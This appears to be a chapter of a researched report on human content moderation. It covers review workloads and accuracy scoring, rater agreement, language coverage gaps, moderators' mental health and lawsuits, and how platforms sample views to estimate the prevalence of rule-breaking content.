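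Because each queue holds similar suspected violations, a moderator working through the hate speech queue knows what the software or the complainant suspected before reading each post. This saves time, but it may make the moderator less likely to notice when a post is a scam instead.

A moderator reviewing a video has the picture and sound, and often a title and description. Interviews published by longform.social describe a TikTok moderator in Johannesburg who watches a clip of self-harm a few times to find violations, then tags the rules it breaks. She has the same speed and quality targets as a colleague whose queue is full of cooking videos.

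The content on screen rarely makes clear what the poster meant, and even human reviewers find this hard to judge. Halevy and colleagues point out that a social network would probably remove a picture of a bloody body but might allow one that showed a birth. A slur can be an attack when an outsider uses it but friendly among the people it describes.

The decision itself is a series of questions. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, turned Twitter's 2022 rule on hateful conduct into instructions for people labelling tweets. In simplified form, they ask:

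1. Is the tweet abusive, or does it promote violence? If neither, it is neutral.
2. Does it target people for something like their race, religion, gender or sexual orientation? If not, it is merely offensive, and this rule allows it.
3. Does it threaten those people or call for physical harm? If so, it is violent hate.

A platform's moderator also has to consider many other rules and exceptions, such as one for a post that repeats a slur to condemn it. The moderator can then leave the post up, pass it to a colleague or act against it, for example by removing or demoting it. Some videos need repeated checks, so Facebook's system can pause the job and return it to the queue later. Halevy and colleagues describe a general process for social networks in which a post sent to reviewers comes down if several of them agree that it breaks a rule.

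### Nineteen seconds

Estimates of moderators' workload vary a lot. Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Paul Barrett that gives a figure of 600 to 800 items a day, or 36 to 48 seconds each over eight hours without a break. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that moderators in India had about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, which leaves 19 seconds per item, or about 14 if only six of the hours are productive.

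The Indian figure comes from *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025), which draws on interviews with 16 moderators. That group is too small to establish what is normal across the industry, but the interviews show how a quota can change decisions. Moderators picked the posts they could judge quickly and left the complicated ones waiting. Some relied on tools that removed flagged words, because that was faster than thinking about the context.

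The software's design also mattered. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and demoting it took four. If each step takes three seconds (an assumption), demotion uses six more of the moderator's 19 seconds. One moderator said they "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time", according to NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed*. A platform could therefore remove posts that its own rules say it should only demote, because removal takes fewer steps.

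### What an accuracy target measures

The Indian moderators also had to get at least 95% of decisions right. TBIJ (2025), a British investigative newsroom, interviewed 13 current and former TikTok moderators in Turkey, who also described strict accuracy targets. TELUS Digital's *Strengthening a global social media giant’s brand reputation*, an undated advertisement for the outsourcing company, presents an average accuracy score of 89% as an achievement.

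To produce such a score, a platform usually has a more experienced person judge some of the moderator's decisions again and counts how often the two agree. The score measures only agreement, and the checker makes mistakes too. If both are right on 95% of yes-or-no decisions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of posts, so a moderator who meets the target will appear to miss it.

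Luck also matters when the sample is small. If a perfect checker reviews 50 decisions by a moderator who really is 95% accurate, the checker has a 46% chance of finding three or more mistakes, which would put the moderator's score below target.

The accuracy target can also reward carelessness. In a queue where 5% of posts break a rule, a moderator who approves everything unread will score 95%. Scoring decisions on rule-breaking posts separately from decisions on acceptable ones would expose this.

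### How often trained readers agree

Platforms publish little about how often their moderators agree with one another. The best recent evidence comes from a study in which Tonneau and colleagues trained 36 people to label 540,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Three native speakers judged each tweet independently.

The researchers report agreement as *kappa*, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

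kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when violations are rare. Suppose two people each mark 20 of 1,000 tweets as scams, but only five of those tweets are the same. They agree on 97% of tweets, nearly all of which neither person marked. By chance they would agree on 96.08%, so kappa is only 0.23.

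The real results for scams were about that low:

| Judgement | Average kappa across eight languages | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam or not | 0.25 | 0.13 (Indonesian) | 0.39 (Arabic) |
| Hateful, offensive or neutral | 0.47 | 0.36 (Spanish) | 0.65 (Turkish) |
| Violent or non-violent hate | 0.67 | 0.45 (Spanish) | 0.79 (Indonesian) |
| Adult content or not | 0.71 | 0.56 (English) | 0.92 (Turkish) |

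People can usually recognise pornography from the text, while a scam may look like an ordinary offer until someone checks who is behind it. Local knowledge may also help labellers agree. Kappa for the three-way hate speech judgement was 0.42 on English tweets from anywhere, but 0.64 on tweets from the United States and 0.63 on tweets from India. Different people labelled each set, which may explain some of the gap.

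Platform moderators might do better or worse than this. They get more practice and can often see images, which the labellers couldn't. But they have more rules to apply and less time, and the researchers sent back any batch in which a labeller had missed a planted test item.

Low agreement can also result from a badly written question. In *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) of Google demonstrate this with synthetic data on three reviewers answering nine questions about each of 1,528 products. Kappa was 0.65 on one question and 0.09 on another. The wording may have caused the 0.09, so retraining the reviewers would be a poor first response.

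### Three moderators and one disputed post

Asking three moderators and going with the majority settles disagreements, but it gives a careful moderator and a careless one the same vote. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020), short for Confidence of Labels and Raters, describes how Facebook used software to weight the votes. For each moderator, the software estimates how often they flag posts that break a rule and how often they clear posts that don't.

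Here are three invented moderators who have judged the same post:

| Moderator | Share of violations flagged | Share of innocent posts cleared | Verdict on this post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 98% | breaks a rule |
| Ben | 60% | 90% | fine |
| Chloe | 60% | 90% | fine |

Suppose 20% of posts in this queue break a rule. If the post is a violation, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.152. If it is innocent, the chance is 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0162. The probability that it breaks a rule is therefore:

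(0.20 × 0.152) ÷ (0.20 × 0.152 + 0.80 × 0.0162) = 0.70

A majority vote would leave the post up, although it probably breaks a rule. Ben and Chloe miss 40% of violations, so their approval is weak evidence, while Ana, who flagged it, hardly ever flags a post that follows the rules. The result also depends on how many posts in the queue break a rule. If only 2% did, the same three verdicts would give just a 16% probability that this post breaks one.

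Since 70% is not very certain, the platform can ask a fourth person. If someone with Ana's record also flags the post, the probability rises to 99%. CLARA requests extra reviews only when its confidence is too low. Facebook found that this took up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting (*Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation of human decisions*, 2020).

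CLARA estimates the moderators' error rates and the right answers from posts that several people have judged, without being given either. It starts with a rough assumption about how accurate moderators are and uses it to estimate which posts break a rule. It then uses those estimates to revise each moderator's error rates. If 1,000 posts probably include 200 violations and Ben flagged 120 of those, CLARA estimates that he catches 60% of violations. The new rates change the estimates for the posts, and the process repeats many times. In each round, CLARA draws possible answers at random, choosing likelier answers more often, and the variation between rounds shows how uncertain the result is.

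This works badly when moderators make the same mistake. If all three misread a piece of slang in the same way, their agreement makes CLARA more confident in the wrong answer. Facebook's researchers noticed that moderators tended to make more mistakes on difficult posts, and in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (2022) they let each moderator's error rates vary with the classifier's score. That helps with posts that are also difficult for the classifier, but it wouldn't help much if all the moderators had learned the wrong rule from their training material.

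Repeat reviews also take a lot of time. If three people judged every post that Facebook's reviewers opened, the reviewers could cover at most 0.13% of posts, down from the earlier ceiling of 0.38%.

### Hints for long videos

Reviewers of long videos may not have time to watch the part that matters. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google tried to direct its reviewers to that part.

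A model scores each short stretch of a video for particular violations. The first design covered seven rules and showed reviewers the scores as a line graph under the video, so they could jump to the peaks. The second covered 18 rules and marked suspicious segments on the timeline for reviewers to accept or reject. Google set the model to catch as many violations as it could while keeping at least 40% of its suggestions correct.

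To test the designs, Google had one expert and two ordinary reviewers judge each video separately. It drew them from pools of 150 experts and 400 ordinary reviewers who did this work every day. The experts had no fixed productivity targets, so they could watch more thoroughly. Google treated their decisions as correct.

| Videos tested | Change | Number of videos | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
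| Sample of all traffic | graph added | 3,456 | +9.8% | +1.4% |
| Sample of all traffic | segments added to graph | 2,914 | +10.0% | +5.6% |
| Only videos with hints | graph added | 3,319 | +4.2% | +3.6% |
| Only videos with hints | segments added to graph | 682 | +7.0% | +14.3% |

These are relative changes, so if reviewers had caught 50% of violating videos before, a 5.6% improvement would bring them to about 53%. On the videos with hints, adding segments also cut disagreement by about a third. The graph shortened reviews by 14% for violating videos over ten minutes long and by 20% for those over thirty minutes.

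Suggesting segments to reviewers could lead them to stop looking anywhere else, but Deodhar and colleagues saw little sign of this. Reviewers accepted 35% of the suggested segments, close to the share the model was expected to get right, and 56% of the segments they submitted did not overlap with any suggestion.

Neither figure is conclusive, because reviewers can reject the right number of hints and still reject the wrong ones, and the 56% doesn't show how many more violations they would have found unaided. When Google extended the hints from two kinds of violence to nine, recall for violence rose by 35%, so reviewers evidently notice more of what the software points out. The hints covered 18 of the hundreds of rules in Google's rulebook. A useful test would compare how many violations of the other rules reviewers catch with and without hints.

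Hints are most likely to narrow a reviewer's attention when time is short and the violation is new. Someone with two minutes to review a half-hour video will go straight to the segments the model marked, and the model can't mark a kind of violation it has never learned. Google retrains the model on what reviewers submit, so the model may keep missing whatever they miss.

### Posts in a language the moderator can't read

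Hints cannot make up for a moderator's inability to understand a post. The platforms' EU transparency reports show large gaps in the languages their moderators cover. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 but none dedicated to Maltese or Irish, as Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight but lacks Maltese and Irish experts*. By the first half of 2026, the total had fallen 41% to 3,738, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026).

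X had one moderator for Bulgarian, and users posted about 92,000 tweets a day in that language, The Media Leader reports. At 30 seconds each, that person could open 720 tweets a day, or 0.8%. Yet Bulgarian was one of only two languages with more moderators per post than English. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian but 78 times the posts, so the share they could open was roughly 0.01%. Some languages had no moderators, and those languages account for an average of 31% of tweets in the countries where they are official, according to *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*.

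Tonneau and colleagues simulated what X's moderators could achieve if software ranked tweets for them, using the staff numbers in the company's October 2023 report. In English, French and German, the moderators could prevent a meaningful share of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. The simulation assumed that three people would review each tweet, so it probably overstates how many moderators X would need, but that assumption doesn't explain the differences between languages.

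The best-known failure of this kind happened in Myanmar. Facebook had very few moderators who could read Burmese in the years before 2017, when the army's attacks drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. Hate speech against the Rohingya had spread widely on Facebook. More moderators who could read Burmese could have removed some of the incitement, though they would not have stopped the army. Nicholas and Bhatia write in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* that poor moderation outside English has fuelled violence and even genocide, particularly where people get most of their news from social media.

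Machine translation lets a platform send a post to a reviewer who doesn't know the language. Lien and Vishwanath report in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* that a leaked document shows Facebook did this with borderline posts. One Chinese phrase in the document means "You go die", but the reviewer saw it translated into English as "Monkey".

Lien and Vishwanath showed four such translations to English speakers in the United States and the originals to Mandarin speakers in Taiwan. After they excluded careless respondents, 175 English speakers and 88 Mandarin speakers remained, and the two groups differed significantly over whether the posts broke the rules. Some of the difference may reflect different standards of acceptability in the two countries. None of the respondents were trained moderators, but training would not help a reviewer recognize a death wish that had been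 translated as "Monkey".

A post counts toward the platform's coverage when a reviewer approves that translation, because the reviewer has opened the post. A video also counts if the reviewer skipped its worst minute, as does a threat read without the previous message needed to understand it. A platform could make its coverage figure more informative by also reporting how many posts went to someone who could read the language and how long that person spent on them.

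## Limiting the harm to moderators

Much of what reaches a review queue is violent or cruel, and reviewing it carefully increases a moderator's exposure to it. Filters and ranking rules are designed to bring rule-breaking posts to the front, so the better they work, the more time moderators spend on the worst material on the platform.

### How a better filter makes the day worse

The figures in the table are all invented. They assume that one post in a thousand on a platform is disturbing, and that a moderator opens 720 posts a day, spending 30 seconds on each.

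| How the platform fills the queue | Disturbing share of the queue | Disturbing posts a day | Time spent on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% | fewer than 1 | about 20 seconds |
| With a mediocre filter | 20% | 144 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| With a good filter | 60% | 432 | 3 hours 36 minutes |

One moderator with the good filter finds 432 disturbing posts, as many as three moderators would find with the mediocre one. The good filter protects users better for the same wages, but one person now sees all the disturbing posts that three would have split, with fewer harmless posts in between.

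Software that acts alone has the opposite effect. When it removes posts that it scores as almost certain violations, as Halevy and colleagues describe, no moderator has to open them. Fingerprint matching blocked more than a million copies of the Christchurch video that people would otherwise have had to judge. Automation can therefore reduce the total number of disturbing posts that moderators see while increasing the number that each of them sees per hour.

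Sending posts to moderators who know the language and the place can also expose them to material involving people they know. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university science teacher, whom Hellerstein calls Wabe, who moderated Facebook posts in Kenya for the outsourcing company Sama. Within a few weeks he recognised friends in the material he reviewed.

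### What the questionnaires measure

Most evidence about moderators' health comes from questionnaires. Three surveys used the CORE-10, which asks ten questions about the past week and scores each answer from 0 to 4. A total of 11 or more is typical of people with a clinical problem, and 13 or more is associated with depression. A high score is a reason to see a clinician, but it doesn't establish a diagnosis.

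Ruth Spence of Middlesex University led the first survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. Her team recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. Moderators whom the job had harmed may have been more willing to respond. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) avoided much of this problem by surveying a single entertainment company, where 160 of about 200 moderators replied. For *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited current and former moderators from 12 African countries through online groups.

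| Survey | Who answered the CORE-10 | Moderate to severe distress |
|---|---|---|
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | 188 volunteers | 34.6% |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 moderators at one company | 24.4% |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 volunteers in Africa | 55% |

The share scoring 13 or more was also lower at the single company, at 34% compared with 48% in the first survey. Self-selection may explain some of the difference, but the company's moderators were also younger and had spent less time in the job. Their average score was still 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a sample of the general population. The African figure may not be strictly comparable, because the researchers describe the category as "severe or moderate to severe", which could start at a score above 13.

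In the African survey, 78% of Meta's moderators were in that category, compared with 47% of TikTok's. This is weak evidence that Meta treated people worse, because all 49 Meta respondents had left the job, while more than half of the TikTok respondents were still moderators, and former moderators were more distressed than current ones overall. The researchers did not recruit current Meta moderators because journalists had recently revealed the secret site where they worked, and the company might have been watching them closely.

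Both of Spence's surveys found more distress among moderators who saw upsetting material every day. At the single company, their distress scores were 4.7 points higher than those of moderators who saw it less than once a month. In the earlier survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks. This suggests working conditions matter a great deal, though guilt about breaks could be a symptom of distress as well as a cause.

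### Five high scores and one diagnosis

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) best illustrates the gap between a questionnaire and a diagnosis. The study compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. Everyone filled in questionnaires and had an interview with a trained clinical interviewer, and a team of psychologists reviewed the interviewer's judgements.

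Five of the 19 moderators (26.3%) scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include unwanted memories of a terrible event and avoiding reminders of it. In the interviews, only one of the 19 (5.3%) currently had PTSD. The questionnaire has a low threshold, and at most one of the five people it flagged had the condition. Because the sample is so small, the interview results are compatible with a true rate anywhere from close to zero to about 26%.

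The interviewers also found differences that did not show up in the questionnaires. The moderators did not score significantly higher than the comparison group on the PTSD questionnaire, but the interviewers rated the moderators' symptoms as clearly more severe, though usually below the level of a disorder. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, and nobody in the comparison group did. Eleven of the 19 moderators had had major depression at some point, compared with seven of the 26 people in the comparison group. The researchers did not examine the moderators before they started the job, so some of that depression may have come earlier.

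Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors, mainly in Asia and Latin America. Of these, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for PTSD and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression. The survey didn't include clinical interviews, so the moderators' actual rate of PTSD could be much lower than 25.9%.

Researchers have had to borrow their tests from other jobs, which is part of the difficulty. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) examined 143 papers that validate psychological measures for related occupations. According to the review, researchers still can't measure reviewers' mental health well enough to inform diagnoses or judge whether a change at work has helped.

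More than 140 of Facebook's moderators in Kenya were diagnosed with severe PTSD, according to a medical report that The Guardian described in December 2024 and Abdelkadir and colleagues quote. A clinical diagnosis is much stronger evidence about the person examined than a questionnaire score. But the moderators had filed the diagnoses in their case against Meta and its contractor, and claimants are not a random sample, so the number doesn't give a rate for Kenyan moderators in general. The defendants could also question whether the work caused the illness. The same limits apply to *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), which describes one moderator with PTSD at a Barcelona hospital and so shows that the injury happens but not how often.

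### Claims in court

In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury. The settlement covered more than 11,000 people, so the average payment before legal fees was less than $5,000. Facebook also agreed to change its review tools, for instance by muting audio by default. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on whether the work had caused the moderators' injuries.

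The Kenyan dispute is harder to resolve because Meta did not employ the moderators directly. Facebook hired Sama in 2019, and Sama brought people from across sub-Saharan Africa to its Nairobi office. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, rejecting the company's argument that local courts had no power over it. The ruling did not decide whether the moderators' claims were justified. The dispute was still going on in November 2026 (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). In a separate claim for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, 30 former moderators accuse Meta and Sama of abuse and intimidation (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

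In Ghana, lawyers for moderators in Accra said in April 2025 that they were preparing similar claims over psychological harm.

Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court that found a moderator's mental illness to be work-related. In a newer Spanish case, a minority union asked a Barcelona court in September 2026 to cancel 2,062 redundancies at Telus, which had lost its moderation contract with Meta. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of those workers had already taken legal action over alleged pay discrimination, and that the union calls the layoffs retaliation. The main unions had agreed to the redundancy package.

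### Blurring and greyscale

The easiest way to protect moderators is to change how images appear on the screen. Meta lets them blur images or view them in greyscale, which may make blood and wounds less vivid.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurred images with working moderators. The moderators reviewed ordinary images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. The 76 who switched to greyscale reported more positive feelings afterwards, while the 37 who switched to blurred images reported fewer and found the blur frustrating. Neither change reduced negative feelings, and blurring, unlike greyscale, made reviews less accurate.

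Everyone in that experiment knew the images had changed and could probably guess why, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting to feel better. A later experiment avoided this by randomly assigning 309 online volunteers to see the same 32 images, most of them disturbing, in their original form, in greyscale or blurred. Afterwards, the three groups did not differ measurably in mood, anxiety or the number of unwanted memories. People who saw blurred images said they had tried hard to imagine the missing details, which may be why the blur did not help. Accuracy was also similar across the groups, with volunteers in each spotting an average of 13.4 to 13.6 of the 14 clear violations.

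In a follow-up, 365 volunteers could choose the image format, as Meta's moderators can. Only 14% chose blurred images and 16% chose greyscale. Half of those who kept the originals said they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose blurring or greyscale often believed it had softened the images, but their mood and anxiety changed as much as everyone else's.

These results are good evidence that a fixed filter won't help much, though the session lasted only about half an hour and the effects could differ over months of full-time work. Giving people control over each image looks more promising. In another experiment with volunteers, people who could uncover parts of a blurred picture as needed felt better than those who saw it clearly, and were just as fast and accurate. The benefit may come as much from having control as from the blur.

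*HateBuffer* (2025) tested software that rewrites hateful comments in milder words and shows the originals on request. In a test with 80 people, those who used it judged comments as accurately as those who didn't, but felt no better and no less tired.

Showing moderators pleasant pictures during breaks also did little. In *Awe Versus Aww* (2022), Cook, Cai and Wohn tested pictures of baby animals or grand landscapes. People who had moderated for longer felt worse, so the researchers concluded that accumulated negative emotion probably cancelled out most of the effect.

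None of these experiments tested muted audio separately. Muting should remove screams, which may be the worst part of a violent video, but it also removes spoken threats and other evidence that a moderator may need.

### Limits on exposure, and counselling

A platform can also limit the hours a moderator spends on disturbing material, or rotate people between harsh queues and mild ones. If a queue needs six hours of review a day and nobody may spend more than two hours on it, the platform needs three people who know the queue's rules instead of one. They can spend the rest of their shifts on spam, so the main cost is training. But a limit is difficult to apply when the platform has only one moderator for a language.

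The evidence for limiting exposure is indirect. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours of distressing material and symptoms, but most of their moderators spent four hours or less on it, probably because employers already capped the time. Such a narrow range could hide a real effect. Spence's surveys found a clear difference between people with daily exposure and people with hardly any. No study described here randomly assigned moderators to different caps or rotations, so we can't tell from this evidence whether two hours is much safer than four.

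Counselling is common, and moderators often like it. At the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed, 61% said the wellbeing service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% said it improved their mental health. Those who used it had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their general distress was no lower. *Content moderator coping strategies*, an earlier anonymous survey, found no link between using such services and either secondary trauma or general distress. These comparisons could understate the benefit, because the people who feel worst have the most reason to see a counsellor. About three in ten at the company had at least some doubts about confidentiality, and they were more distressed than the rest.

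TaskUs, an outsourcing company, followed its own moderators through a resilience programme it ran during paid hours. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), all TaskUs researchers, report in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* that secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly, burnout rose slightly and resilience fell slightly. The study had no comparison group, so the programme may have prevented a steeper decline or had no effect.

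Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the last survey, and they had started out less distressed than the rest. Their initial scores for secondary traumatic stress, on a scale of 10 to 50, averaged 20.2, while the published averages imply about 21.8 for the other 180. The researchers could not tell whether those 180 had left the company, joined too late for a third survey or not answered. If the more distressed moderators tend to leave, a company that looks only at those who stay will underestimate the strain.

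### Pay, permits and secrecy

When Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed 15 of their respondents, the moderators described disturbing videos, but they also complained of low pay, hostile workplaces and wellness programmes that didn't help. Some couldn't safely quit because they had moved to another country for the job and were living there on expired work permits. Blurring images doesn't address these problems.

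Better pay alone may not prevent symptoms. Among the moderators Gauthier and colleagues studied, 58% of the Americans earned at least $90,000 a year, while 79% of the international moderators earned $30,000 or less. Nearly the same share of each group scored above the PTSD cut-off. The American group is tiny and the two groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only a reason to doubt that money is enough. None of these studies tested the effect of higher pay or a permanent contract.

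Talking about their work seems to be one of the few things that help moderators, and the secrecy agreements many of them have to sign may prevent it. In the international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their job had more severe PTSD and depression symptoms. This may be because depressed people talk less, but moderators in the coping survey who turned to colleagues for support were also less distressed. An employer could protect users' data and still let moderators say what kind of material they see and how it affects them.

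### Strain as a limit on the system

Quotas leave little room for breaks. A moderator with a target of 1,500 items in eight hours, like those in the Indian interviews, falls 47 items behind during a 15-minute break and then has to rush the next posts or miss the target. The University of Queensland (2025) reports that these moderators also had minimal mental health support. A platform that wants moderators to rest has to lower the quota by the number of items they miss during breaks, and accept that they will review fewer posts.

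Turnover also reduces capacity because new moderators take time to become reliable. Suppose moderators stay for 12 months and need three months to learn the job. A quarter of the time the platform pays for comes from people who are still learning. If they stayed for three years, the share would fall to a twelfth. These figures are hypothetical, but 46% of moderators at the company Spence and DeMarco surveyed had been in the role for a year or less. Moderators who leave also take their knowledge of slang, local politics and past decisions with them, and in a language with a single moderator, one resignation can end human review.

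Exhausted moderators may also make more mistakes, though these studies did not measure that. Such mistakes would also affect posts the moderators never review, because classifiers are trained on their decisions.

### Whether automation spares people

The strongest case for automation is that nobody should have to watch a known video of a murder or of child abuse again just to confirm what it is. Exact matching prevents that with very few mistakes, which protects moderators more than any form of counselling could.

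The case is weaker for classifiers that still send doubtful posts to people. Spence and DeMarco consider AI filtering a limited protection because moderators must still review what it flags. The software removes the obvious spam and gore, so the remaining posts are likely to need closer attention. If the spam is gone, moderators also lose the dull stretches between bad posts. This effect is plausible, but none of these surveys tested it by following the same moderators before and after a new filter was introduced.

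Building the software also requires people to read harmful text. Workers at Sama in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI to help make ChatGPT safer. Their exposure may be worthwhile, because a finished classifier can spare many others from reading such text.

Losing the job ends a moderator's exposure, but the injury may continue. The former moderators in the African survey were more distressed than the current ones, sometimes years after they had left. The worst affected may have left first, and unemployment may have added to their distress. In either case, a platform that replaces its moderators with software stops causing new injuries but still leaves people who need treatment, often just as they lose their income and access to the company's counsellors.

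Automation helps the remaining moderators less if the platform uses the time saved to cut staff. If software halves the number of disturbing posts that need review, each moderator sees half as many when the platform keeps all its moderators, but as many as before when it dismisses half of them.

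## Estimating what was missed

When a platform cuts its moderation staff or lets software decide more cases, it needs to know whether more rule-breaking posts are getting through. Its review queue can't show this, because it contains only posts that a filter or a user has flagged. Removal counts can't show it either. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that a rise in hate speech removals could mean more hate speech, more moderation or a change in the rules.

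### What the proactive rate leaves out

Facebook has long published a *proactive rate*, the percentage of removed content that its software found before any user reported it. For hate speech, the rate rose from 23.6% when the company began publishing such figures to over 97% by October 2021, according to Facebook (2021). It was about 95% in 2020. Yet Facebook acted on a single-digit percentage of all hate speech, according to internal estimates disclosed by Frances Haugen, the source of the cross-check documents.

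Both figures can be right. Suppose users post 10,000 hateful items. Software finds and removes 475, moderators remove another 25 after complaints, and 9,500 stay up. The proactive rate is 475 out of 500 removed items, or 95%, but the platform has acted on only 5% of the hate speech. If users then stop reporting, the proactive rate rises to 100% while 25 more hateful items stay up.

Makhijani and colleagues also cite figures showing that in the third quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech, and that hate speech accounted for 0.10% to 0.11% of all content views. If the 22.1 million were 5% of the total, about 420 million pieces stayed up. Facebook could therefore say that it found 95% of that quarter's hate speech first, or that only about one view in a thousand was of hate speech, while a critic could say that nearly all hate speech stayed up.

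Facebook acknowledged in 2021 that the proactive rate doesn't show what its systems miss. It argued that the best measure was prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking items, partly because counting removals leaves out the posts it demotes. This is a fair objection to judging Facebook only by the share of hate speech it removed, since a hateful post that almost nobody sees does less harm than one that spreads. But a low prevalence doesn't refute the internal estimates, because prevalence is a share of all views and the estimates are a share of hate speech.

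### Sampling what people see

Facebook (2019) compares measuring prevalence to measuring air pollution, where a regulator samples the air that people breathe. The company samples views instead of posts, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once, whether or not it ever entered a review queue. The sample can therefore include views of posts that nobody flagged, that a moderator wrongly approved, or that moderators removed after thousands of people had seen them.

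Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains how the company makes the estimate. Meta counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen or when someone clicks to enlarge a photo or video. It samples these views, and people label the post in each one as violating or not. They check the whole post, even if the sampled viewer saw only part of it. Two people may label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree.

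Meta publishes the result as a range, such as 0.18% to 0.20%, with 95% confidence. If Meta repeated the measurement many times with new samples, about 95 of every 100 ranges should contain the true value. The range accounts for chance in which views Meta sampled, but not for labellers' consistent mistakes.

The prevalence measure covers parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but not private messages. If harassers moved from public comments to private messages, measured prevalence would fall even though their victims were no better off.

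YouTube publishes a similar measure, the *violative view rate*, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Its reviewers judge a sample of viewed videos, and the company reports the rate as a range. In 2023 Wei and colleagues knew of only three platforms that published prevalence: Facebook, YouTube and Snap. They found Facebook's exact method unclear.

### How many views people have to label

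The number of views a platform has to label depends on how common violations are and how precise the estimate needs to be. For a simple random sample at 95% confidence, the formula is:

views needed = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the prevalence and *d* is the margin of error on either side. To estimate a prevalence of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value, *p* is 0.001 and *d* is 0.0001, so the platform needs about 384,000 views. About 384 of them will show a violation. The relative precision depends almost entirely on that second number, which is why rare violations need enormous samples:

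| Prevalence | Views needed for a margin of one tenth | Reviewers needed to label them in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38,000 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 384,000 | 25 |
| 0.01% | 3.8 million | 254 |
| 0.001% | 38.4 million | 2,541 |

The last column assumes, as before, that one reviewer can open 15,120 items a month. It also assumes one label per view, so having two people label everything would double the figures in that column.

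A sample of 384,000 gives about as precise an estimate for a trillion views as for ten billion. But a platform that wants an equally precise figure for each country or language needs a sample of that size for each one. For the 24 official languages of the EU, that would be 9.2 million labels, or a month's work for about 610 reviewers.

A single global figure takes much less reviewing to estimate, but it can hide a severe local problem. Suppose a country accounts for 0.5% of a platform's views, and the prevalence of hate speech there rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. If nothing changes elsewhere, global prevalence rises from 0.1% to 0.1045%, well within the margin of error. A surge like the one in Myanmar could therefore be almost invisible in the global figure. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) says that an independent group asked the company to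 break down prevalence by area of the world for certain violations.

### When the sample contains no violations

If labellers check *n* random views and find no violations, the platform can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For example, if one view in a million showed a violation, a sample of three million would be clean only about 5% of the time. Ruling out that rate therefore takes about three million clean views, or 25,000 hours of labelling at 30 seconds each. If they find one violation, the platform needs about 4.7 million views to support the same limit.

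For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit, as in its example that no more than 0.04% of views contain terrorist propaganda. A simple random sample of 7,500 views, none of them violating, would be enough to support that limit. The limit is compatible with anything from zero to four million views of terrorist propaganda in every ten billion. Doubling the size of a sample with no violations halves the limit, so it can fall without any improvement on the platform.

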